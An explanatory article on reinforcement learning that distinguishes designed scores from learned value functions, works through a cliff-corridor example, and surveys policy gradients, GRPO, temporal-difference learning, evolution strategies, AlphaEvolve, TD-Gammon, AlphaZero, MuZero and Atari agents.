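# Reinforcement learning from a designed value function, and its limits for general intelligence

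## What a reward, a value function and a success signal are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting, receiving a number that rates the result, and adjusting its behaviour to score higher. It suits problems where people can't show the learner the right action but can write a rule for scoring what it did. The field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), gives as examples a controller that adjusts a petroleum refinery while it runs and a mobile robot that must decide whether to look for more rubbish or head back to its charger.

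Reinforcement learning goes back to early cybernetics. When Sutton and Barto began working on it at the University of Massachusetts in late 1979, they found that most of the earlier researchers had moved on to other problems, such as classifying patterns. Researchers have since made broad claims about it, including Sutton's reward hypothesis (that all goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards) and the later proposal that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. People who argue about these claims often misunderstand each other, partly because the basic term "value function" has two meanings.

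### Agents, environments and episodes

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) illustrates this with an imaginary dialogue. The environment tells the agent the number of its state and how many actions are available, the agent picks one, and the environment replies with some units of reward and the number of the next state. The environment never tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run.

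Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. The calculation of the reward also belongs to the environment, even when it happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it freely would have no task left. This boundary depends on control rather than knowledge. An agent may know everything about how its rewards arise and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

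A policy is the rule, usually a probabilistic one, by which the agent chooses actions. For example, the textbook describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. In the simplest version, the robot distinguishes two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. One policy is "search when high, recharge when low". Another is "search when high, and when low toss a coin to decide whether to wait or search".

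A model lets an agent predict what an action will lead to without taking it. For the can robot, it would be a table of probabilities, such as the chance that searching for a while drains the battery from high to low. An agent with a good model can plan, while one without a model has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. Each unfamiliar action takes up a turn the agent could have used for something that already works, but an agent that never explores may settle on a poor habit. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton says an agent builds its model from everything it senses, not just reward, which is a small but crucial part.

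Many tasks divide into episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting situation to an end. A reset then returns the world to a starting situation, and the agent tries again. A game of chess is an episode, and so is a trip through a maze. Each new episode is assumed to begin independently of how the last one ended, so losing a game of chess doesn't change the starting position of the next. Other tasks have no natural end, such as running a chemical plant or operating a robot with a long working life.

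### From reward to return

The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. With R₁ for the first reward, R₂ for the second and so on, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full whenever it comes. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. In between, later rewards count for less, which favours quick routes. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

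Kaelbling and colleagues offer three readings of the discount factor γ: an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or a mathematical device that keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. They construct a small environment with three paths that give rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step, where the paths with larger rewards take longer to start giving them. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead should take the first path. With γ = 0.9 the second is best, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should take the third. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so specifying them is not enough to determine the best behaviour.

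### Two things called a value function

In the textbooks, a value function predicts the return that an agent can expect from each state onwards if it follows a given policy. In Sutton and Barto's noughts and crosses example, the program keeps a table of its current estimates of the chance of winning from each possible board. Boards already won get 1, boards already lost or drawn get 0, and the rest start at 0.5 as a guess. The program then corrects these guesses as it plays. Sutton and Barto call the finished table "the learned value function".

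In arguments about AI, people also use "value function" to mean the rule a designer writes to define which outcomes count as good. This rule is an input to learning, not a prediction, and it exists before the agent takes any action.

The two senses are easy to confuse because the ordinary word "value" fits both. Even technical writers sometimes mix them. Kaelbling and colleagues write that the reward signal communicates "the value of this state transition", and Murphy describes the reward function as measuring the value of an action in the same sentence that introduces the value function as something separate. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever uses the textbook sense when he says that a chess player who loses a piece need not finish the game to know that something went wrong. Patel later suggests that a language model acting as a judge could also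 be called a value function. Whether the term fits depends on what the judge does. If it grades finished answers against instructions that somebody wrote, it is applying a designer's rule. If it estimates from half-finished work how well things will turn out, it is making a prediction. Sutskever's comparison with human emotions doesn't fit neatly into either category, since he supposes that evolution hardcoded part of the mechanism, in which case it would be a prediction that the individual did not have to learn.

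A *designed value function*, or *score* for short, is a rule fixed by a designer that gives a number to outcomes or behaviour. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at a time step, computed from the score. A *learned value function* is the agent's own prediction of its return, which is the sum of the rewards it will receive from a given situation onward. In chess, the score might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This score doesn't rate positions in the middle of the game, so a learned value function is useful there.

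### A corridor beside a cliff

The simplest score is a success-or-failure signal, which has two values and arrives once, at the end of an attempt. The noughts-and-crosses program learns from this kind of signal because the example treats draws and losses as equally bad.

A toy problem shows what such a signal contains. An agent starts on the first square of a corridor of four squares in a row, with a cliff along one side. On every square, it can either move forward or step off the cliff, which ends the episode. Moving forward from the fourth square reaches the end of the corridor, which also ends the episode and scores 1. Every other move scores 0, and rewards are not discounted.

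Suppose the agent doesn't know which action is which and chooses between them with equal probability on every square. We can work out the learned values for this policy by hand, starting from the fourth and last square. There the agent has an even chance of finishing or falling, so the value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1/2. On the third square it has an even chance of falling or moving on to a square with value 1/2, which gives 1/4. The same step gives 1/8 for the second square and 1/16 for the first. Because the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each value is the probability of success from that square. On average, out of sixteen attempts, eight end with a fall from the first square, four from the second, two from the third and one from the fourth, and one attempt succeeds.

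On the first square, both actions bring an immediate reward of 0, so the reward alone gives no reason to prefer either. The learned values favor moving forward, because it leads to a square worth 1/8, while stepping off leads to nothing. These values depend on the policy. If the agent switches to always moving forward, every square becomes worth 1, although the designer has not changed the score.

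Murphy works through a similar corridor, a short row of squares with a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else. On the middle square, an agent that does not discount has no reason to prefer a step towards the goal to a step away from it, since it can always turn round later and both actions are worth 1. The direct route is better only if the agent discounts. Beside the cliff, the agent needs no discount to prefer the right step, because it cannot undo a wrong step.

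The designer could have given partial credit in the corridor by using a graded score, which has more than two values. When the episode ends, the agent might receive a quarter of a point for every forward step it made, so that a fall from the third square scores 1/2. Or the designer could give each quarter-point immediately, as a reward for that step. Textbook examples of stepwise rewards include rewarding a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion, and subtracting one point for each time step a robot takes to escape a maze. Researchers call frequent rewards like these dense, and call a reward sparse when it is zero almost everywhere.

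Here are the values of the four squares under the random policy for each way of scoring:

| Scoring rule | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure, at the end | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Graded, at the end | 15/64 | 15/32 | 11/16 | 7/8 |
| A quarter-point at every forward step | 15/64 | 7/32 | 3/16 | 1/8 |

The graded score and the stepwise reward give the first square the same value because their rewards add up to the same total over a whole episode. As the agent advances, the values rise under the graded score but shrink under the stepwise reward. They shrink because a value counts only future rewards, and the agent has already collected part of the total. A low learned value therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agent is doing badly. Walking forward is the best policy under all three rules, but they differ in how much the agent learns from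 a failed attempt. The success-or-failure signal, for example, is 0 whether the agent falls from the first square or the fourth.

Anyone who can see the corridor could tell the agent to walk forward, and then no score would be necessary. A score is useful when nobody can name the right action, but it is not obvious what else must be true of a task for the agent to learn from the score alone. The corridor is also so short that one random attempt in sixteen succeeds, so an agent that keeps trying soon receives a 1. Researchers disagree about whether a score with only two values is still enough when successes are far rarer.

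An agent that keeps choosing at random will fall fifteen times, on average, before it first reaches the end. In a simulation, each fall takes only a moment of processing, and the agent then starts again. The can-collecting robot can also continue after its battery dies. It loses three points, and a person rescues it and returns it to a full charge. The designed score for the corridor marks a fall as worthless from the start, but a learned value function that begins as a guess contains nothing about the cliff until the agent learns about it. The only way to learn described so far is to go over the edge, which requires a reset that may not be possible after a real fall.

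## Learning when only a score is available

A designer who wants an agent to cross the cliff corridor could tell it the right action on each square, show it recordings of another agent crossing, or give it a map with the cliff marked. If the designer can supply only a score, most of the usual machine learning methods can't be used, and the agent has to try actions and see how they score.

### What each method needs

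Sutton and Barto distinguish two kinds of feedback. Instructive feedback names the correct action, whatever the learner did. Evaluative feedback rates the action the learner took, without revealing whether another would have been better. An instructor beside the corridor would call out "forward" even to an agent that had just stepped off the edge. Evaluative feedback would give that attempt only a score of 0, and an agent that has never received any other score can't tell whether it could have done better.

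Supervised learning uses instructive feedback, meaning example situations paired with the correct response to each. Imitation learning takes its examples from recordings of someone who can already do the task. Planning doesn't need to be given the correct actions, but Kaelbling and colleagues note that it requires a model specified in advance.

Most neural networks learn by gradient optimisation. A policy is usually a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the score changes as that parameter changes. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards from the score through every calculation that led to it, so the programmer needs a smooth formula for each calculation.

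Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* why this fails for an agent that acts. Nobody has a formula for the environment's responses. If the agent picks between separate actions, a small change in θ usually changes nothing, but occasionally it switches an action. In the corridor, a policy that always takes its higher-rated action scores 0 over one range of parameters and 1 over another, so the slope is zero within both ranges.

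| Method | What somebody must supply | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The correct action for each example situation | The label "forward" for every square |
| Imitation | Recordings of competent behaviour | Another agent's crossings |
| Planning | A model and a score | A map of where each action leads, and which end scores 1 |
| Ordinary gradient optimisation | A score that is a known, smooth function of the parameters | A formula for the chance of success |
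| Reinforcement learning | A score for what the agent tried | The 0 or 1, which the agent combines with its own record of the steps |
| Evolutionary search | A score for what the agent tried | The 0 or 1 alone |

### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning can recover a usable slope by making the agent choose at random. If the policy gives each action a probability, the expected return changes smoothly with those probabilities, even though the result of any single attempt jumps between 0 and 1. Write τ for the sequence of situations and actions in an episode, p(τ; θ) for its probability, G(τ) for its return and J(θ) for the expected return. With the sums running over all possible episodes, and ∇ standing for the gradient with respect to θ:

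J(θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) G(τ)

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇p(τ; θ) G(τ)

∇J(θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) ∇log p(τ; θ) G(τ) = E[ G(τ) ∇log p(τ; θ) ]

The third line uses the rule that the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so ∇p = p ∇log p. This turns the sum into an average over episodes, written E, which the agent can estimate by playing a few episodes instead of listing every possible one.

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Changing θ changes how the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to a given action, so the environment's terms have a slope of zero. Only the slopes of the terms for the agent's choices remain, and the agent can calculate those from its policy. The environment affects the result only through which episodes happen and what they score, and the agent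 finds out both by acting.

The agent plays an episode, computes which change to θ would have made its actions more likely, and moves θ in that direction in proportion to the return. Williams published this method as REINFORCE in 1992, and the methods now used to train language models with scores descend from it.

The smallest example has one decision and two actions, a right one that scores 1 and a wrong one that scores 0. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of the right action, which is between 0 and 1 for any θ. When the agent picks the right action, the return is 1 and ∇log p is 1 − p, so the update is 1 − p. When it picks the wrong one, the return is 0 and so is the update. The agent picks the right action with probability p, so the average update is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

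A success at p = 0.01 still moves θ a long way, by 0.99 before any scaling, but it happens once in a hundred attempts, and the other ninety-nine leave θ where it was. A supervised learner who got the correct label would receive the update of 1 − p on every example. The policy gradient is that same update multiplied by p, so at p = 0.01 one label is worth a hundred attempts on average. (How much information one such attempt carries is a related question with its own arithmetic.)

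### The baseline

The updates are also noisy. Suppose the designer adds 10 points to both outcomes, so that the right action scores 11 and the wrong one 10. The task is the same, but at p = 0.5 the agent now moves θ by +5.5 after a right action and by −5 after a wrong one. The average update is still 0.25, but each individual update is at least 20 times that size.

The agent can remove these swings by subtracting a baseline from the return before making the update. The baseline is typically the average return so far or the learned value of the current situation. With a baseline of 10.5, the right action gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the wrong one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every attempt, including a failure, moves θ by exactly the right amount. Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, because probabilities add up to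 1, and making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. A baseline doesn't make rare successes common, and at p = 0.01 the average update is about 0.01 with or without one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models with scores, has the model answer the same question several times. It uses the group's average score as a baseline, subtracting it from each answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*). An older, related method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually gets its baseline from a learned value function. When every answer in a GRPO group fails, every difference from the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

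### Temporal-difference learning

The plain policy gradient gives every action in an episode the same credit, so a chess player who blunders and wins anyway would learn to blunder slightly more often. The difficulty of working out which actions caused a result is called the credit assignment problem. It adds noise to the gradient, and Salimans and colleagues calculate that the gradient's variance rises almost in proportion to the number of steps in the episode.

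Temporal-difference learning attacks the problem by updating a learned value function after every step. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward R, it applies the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α, the step size, is a number between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent predicted at s and what it predicts one step later, counting the reward it picked up on the way. If the new prediction is higher, the old one moves up towards it.

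In the corridor, take α = 0.5, no discount, and initial guesses of 0 everywhere. Falls before the first success change nothing, because they confirm a prediction of 0. On the first success, the moves between squares also change nothing, since they lead from one 0 to another. Only the final move carries a reward, and it lifts the last square from 0 to 0.5. On the second success, the agent steps from the third square onto one worth 0.5, so the third square rises to 0.25, and then the last square moves half the remaining distance to 1, which makes it 0.75. If the successes continue without a fall, the values spread backwards:

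| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After three | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After four | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

This is slow when every attempt succeeds. An agent that waited until the end of each attempt and then moved the value of every visited square halfway towards the final result would have all four squares at 0.5 after a single success. Temporal-difference learning has the advantage when an attempt goes partly right. Suppose that after two successes the agent walks to the third square and falls, scoring 0. The agent that waits for the end lowers its values for the first three squares from 0.75 to 0.375, although the mistake was made on the third. The temporal-difference learner halves the value of the third square but raises the second from 0 to 0.125, because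 the second led to a square with a higher value.

To choose actions from such values without a model, the agent can keep a separate value for each action in each state and pick the action with the highest value, as in Q-learning. It can also use the temporal-difference error in place of the return in the policy gradient, as in actor-critic methods. Both approaches learn from targets that are themselves estimates, so a wrong value on one square spreads to its neighbours. Salimans and colleagues warn that approximate value functions may bias the gradient. Discounting reduces noise by shortening the effective episode, but it also misleads the agent if actions have long-lasting effects.

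### Evolution strategies

In 1996, Kaelbling and colleagues divided methods for solving reinforcement-learning problems into two kinds. The first estimates how useful actions are in particular states, as temporal-difference learning does. The second searches through whole behaviours for one that does well, and ignores what happens within an episode. They wrote that it was not yet clear which kind works best in which circumstances. Thirty years later, researchers are still debating this question, now about language models.

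Evolution strategies belong to the whole-behaviour camp. The method takes one set of parameters, makes N copies, adds different random noise to each copy, and has every copy attempt the task. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that earned high scores and away from the noise that earned low ones:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

Here εₙ is the noise in copy n, and Zₙ is that copy's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The method uses the log-probability identity again, but with the randomness in the parameters instead of the actions. Because each copy draws its noise once per attempt, the part of the variance that grows with episode length in the policy gradient doesn't grow here. The drawback is that the search space has as many dimensions as there are parameters.

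Tim Salimans, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. On most of the games it matched the final performance of A3C, then a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it needed three to ten times as much data. It partly made up for this by running quickly on many processors in parallel, since each had to send the others only one number per episode. With 1,440 processors, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. The researchers recommended the method for long episodes in which actions have lasting effects and no good value estimates exist.

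*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used random noise to train language models with billions of parameters, though most researchers had assumed this would fail in a space that large. It used a population of only 30. The models were trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven base models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better version of GRPO and 17.9 for PPO. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from almost zero to 14.4%, while GRPO left it at 0.5% or lower. GRPO learns by comparing the scores of answers in a group, so it learns nothing when they all fail, which may explain this result. The paper also reported that evolution strategies usually needed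 less than a fifth as many training evaluations to reach the same accuracy.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, then ran the same evolution-strategies code against a different implementation of GRPO. Two of the base models appear in both papers, so their Countdown accuracies (in %) can stand side by side, with the better GRPO result where there were two:

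| Base model | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The evaluation protocols differ, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But GRPO's scores rose far more from one laboratory to the other than those of evolution strategies did, so much of evolution strategies' large lead in the first paper was probably due to a weak GRPO run. Abdi and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks with two models and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. The methods took a similar number of update steps to reach their peak on every task except Countdown, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold saving.

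Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies and GRPO performed about equally well on a newer model with four billion parameters. With 300 rounds of training, evolution strategies did slightly better on all four of their tasks. But when they trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds each, evolution strategies moved the parameters roughly 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. Their explanation is that most directions in parameter space have no effect on the task. Scores carry no information about those directions, so the noise there never quite cancels, and the parameters drift in a random walk whose squared length grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of steps. This drift lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 77.5% to 73.8%, while under GRPO it rose to 78.3%.

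There is also some evidence of a benefit. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any of several sampled answers was right. On the easier problems, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at two samples and outperformed it with more. Hayes and several of the others also worked on the 2025 paper, so researchers outside the group still need to check this finding.

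### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, also works from the total score of each candidate, but its candidates are computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluation function that runs any candidate and returns one or more numbers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system picks a program from its database and gives it to a language model along with earlier attempts and their scores. The language model proposes edits, the evaluator runs the edited program, and the system adds the result to the database for possible use in the next round.

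Here the mutations come from a language model trained on a great deal of code, whereas in ordinary evolutionary search they are blind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) emphasises that the model's edits respect a program's syntax and build on the logic of its predecessors. The model itself doesn't change during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which adjusts a model's weights to the problem it is working on.

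The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, where the aim is to use as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a procedure with 48 that works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known count for 38, beat it for 14, and fell short on the other two. DeepMind's earlier reinforcement learning program, AlphaTensor, had reduced the count for 4 × 4 matrices to 47, but only in an arithmetic with just two numbers.

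The result also depended on gradients. The researchers started AlphaEvolve from a standard gradient-based program for finding such procedures, and AlphaEvolve improved that program by editing its code. The outer search used only scores (the lowest count that the program reached, and how often it got there from different random starts), while the program itself used ordinary gradients on a smooth measure of error. Novikov and colleagues also note that the score must be computable automatically, a limit that applies to every method in the last two rows of the first table. They left out problems that require experiments by hand.

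### Is reinforcement learning the method for this case?

People often recommend reinforcement learning, with good reason, when a designer has only a value function, in the sense of a score. If nobody knows the right actions, can predict the environment, or can write the score as a smooth function of the parameters, then supervised learning, imitation, planning and backpropagation from the score each lack an input they need, but the policy gradient can still be used. If the task also unfolds in steps that the agent can observe, temporal-difference learning can use information from failed attempts that a search by total score discards. The extra data that evolution strategies needed on Atari gives a rough idea of how much this can help.

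However, part of the claim's appeal comes from how reinforcement learning is defined. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a class of problems rather than a set of techniques. If any method that learns behaviour from a score by trial and error counts as reinforcement learning, the claim is true but nearly trivial. Murphy calls it a class of methods, but he also counts gradient-free search as reinforcement learning. The claim is informative only if the term means methods that use the agent's action probabilities or the values of intermediate states, and under that definition it has two problems.

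Engineers use reinforcement learning in many cases where they have more than a score. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, learned partly from human play. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human examples but had the rules of the game as a perfect model. In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a language model to give short answers, and their data already contained the shortest correct answer to each question. They could have taught the model those answers directly, but they used them only to compute a score from the difference in length.

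Andrey Kurenkov thinks this is often a mistake. In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018), he imagines somebody who learns a board game by losing thousands of times because a friend has explained the legal moves but not the aim. AlphaGo Zero needed a day of training and thousands of human lifetimes' worth of games to reach a level that almost any human beginner can match. For most tasks, he argues, people know what they want and could supply demonstrations or instructions without limiting what the agent eventually learns. The two-action case supports him on efficiency, since labels help most when success is rare. But an agent that only copies cannot find out that a different move scores higher, which is a reason to use a score even when demonstrations exist, as AlphaGo did.

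The other difficulty is that even when only a score is available, a rival method sometimes needs as few trials as reinforcement learning, or fewer. Kurenkov cites work co-authored by Ben Recht in which random search over linear policies matched the best data efficiency of model-free reinforcement learning on simulated walking tasks. Qiu and colleagues reported a fivefold saving, but this example is weaker because Abdi and colleagues found the two methods so close. AlphaEvolve got better results than an earlier reinforcement-learning system on complex 4 × 4 matrices, but that does not show which system used fewer trials. When a model of the environment is available, the agent can plan with it or practise inside it, and may need far fewer trials in the real environment.

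Reinforcement learning may lose most of its advantage when it is used to train language models. GRPO gives a whole answer one score and does not estimate the value of the steps along the way, so it has little advantage over a method that ignores the steps, and near-equal results are roughly what one would expect. Reinforcement learning is most likely to be the right method where attempts keep passing through the same situations, as they do in the corridor, because a value learned in one attempt can be used in the next.

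## What the solved problems had in common

Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible positions, so two games rarely share a position after the opening, and a table of learned values like the corridor's would be useless. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes using a neural network instead. A network gives similar values to similar positions, so the result of one game changes its estimates for many positions that have never come up. Tesauro's program became one of the best-known early successes of reinforcement learning, and its critics and admirers have argued ever since about why it worked.

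### TD-Gammon

The network plays both sides. On each turn it rates every position that a legal move could lead to, and the program makes the move with the highest rating. The score arrives only at the end of the game, when it records which side won and whether the win was a gammon, which counts double. In between, the program adjusts the network's weights w after every move:

w ← w + α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

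Yₜ is the network's prediction at move t, and the sum runs over all moves k up to t. At the last move, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. At λ = 0, only the latest prediction changes, as in the corridor. With λ = 0.5, the first success there would have given the four squares values of 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 at once.

Tesauro started his networks with random weights. They played so badly at first that games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. The best network's only input was the number of checkers at each location, yet after 200,000 games it played at a strong intermediate level. It was roughly as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games.

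In the versions that challenged masters, Tesauro added Neurogammon's handcrafted features, which encode concepts that experts use. Later versions also searched two half-moves ahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. That version was trained on 1.5 million games, according to *TD-Gammon* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a secondary source.

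TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For thirty years nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving one checker to an exposed point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it, and the old move virtually disappeared from tournaments. A program trained to copy those experts would have learned the weaker move.

Tesauro partly credits his program's success to the dice, which carry it into positions it would not have chosen and help ensure that even random games end. In a game without dice, two random players might repeat the same moves forever and never receive a score. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, replaced temporal-difference learning with simple hill-climbing, in which the current champion plays altered copies of itself, and still got a competitive backgammon player. It is therefore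 hard to credit the learning rule with the whole result. Backgammon itself and practice against an opponent of similar strength must have contributed.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), none of which uses dice. At the end of each game it gets a score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, at three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and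 drew the rest.

AlphaZero had no handwritten rating of positions, but it used the exact rules of the game to search ahead as well as to enforce legal moves and decide results. Before each training move, it ran 800 simulations. Each simulation followed promising moves from the current position, used the rules to compute the resulting positions, and used the network to rate the last one. The program then picked its move according to how often the search had tried each one.

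Training moves the network's predicted result towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the search's preferences. These preferences work like the instructive feedback in supervised learning because they indicate the preferred moves for every position, but AlphaZero generates them from the rules and its own estimates, without human labels. In a game of 100 moves, counting both sides, the search runs 80,000 simulations, and the game produces one final result.

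*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a player can be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested whether the search needed the exact rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, they replaced the rules with a model that their program, MuZero, learns. One function turns the observed board into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an imagined move and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third predicts the final result and the probabilities of the next moves. Training compares these predictions, over five steps at a time, with what the program observed and the move probabilities its search produced. The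 hidden state does not have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model still worked well when the search had ten seconds per move instead of the tenth of a second it had in training. So AlphaZero's strength did not depend on searching with perfect rules. MuZero still needed a program to enforce the rules in every training game and list the legal moves for the position actually on the board.

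### An opponent of equal strength

A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and can't learn from the score, because it is always the same. In the earlier example with one decision, the average policy-gradient update was p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, which is largest at p = 1/2. This is also the variance of a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how much results differ from game to game.

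In chess, the chance of winning falls quickly as the opponent gets stronger. Under the Elo formula that Schrittwieser and colleagues use, a player whose opponent is rated d points higher wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), ignoring draws.

| Opponent's lead in rating points | Chance of winning | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

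An agent that plays against a copy of itself has no advantage over its opponent, however much it improves. Winning therefore gets harder as fast as the agent gets better, without the designer changing how games are scored. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its games with the best player so far, and a new version replaced that player only if it won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero skips this test and always uses its latest version.

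Draws weaken the effect. If nine games in ten are drawn, only the tenth helps separate good play from bad. Tesauro also warns that in games without dice, a program trained by self-play may explore a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against itself. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to its choice of moves during training. A beginner and a champion would both score 50% against copies of themselves, so researchers need outside opponents such as Stockfish to find out whether the program has improved.

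### Atari games

Most Atari games have no equal opponent whose part a copy of the agent could play, but many have scores that rise in small steps. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a network that learned by Q-learning, without a model of the game, and its reward was the change in score. An emulator, a program that reproduces the old console, supplied the screen images and restarted the game after each episode. The games' makers had designed the scoring years earlier for human players, who also need some sign of progress before the end.

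The amount of practice is enormous by human standards. MuZero used 20 billion frames for each game, which is about ten and a half years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The computers processed them in 12 hours. MuZero's median score across 57 games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. But it scored 0 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, where the human testers scored about 4,750 and 6,460.

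*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains why random exploration fails in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn the first reward, a golden key, the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never completes this sequence. The deep Q-network (DQN), which explored mostly this way, still had a score of 0 after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play.

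Researchers made progress by using more than the score to guide learning. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) describes agents that learned from demonstrations, and Go-Explore, which first finds a successful route and then makes it reliable. In *Agent57* (2020), Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues trained a family of policies that ranged from very exploratory to purely reward-seeking, with a mechanism that chose between them. Theirs was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games, including the two on which MuZero had scored nothing.

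Agent57's full results come from 90 billion frames per game, about 47 years of play. A later paper, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), reports that after only 200 million frames its agent, MEME, doubled Agent57's score on *Asteroids* but reached about a sixth of Agent57's score on *Alien*.

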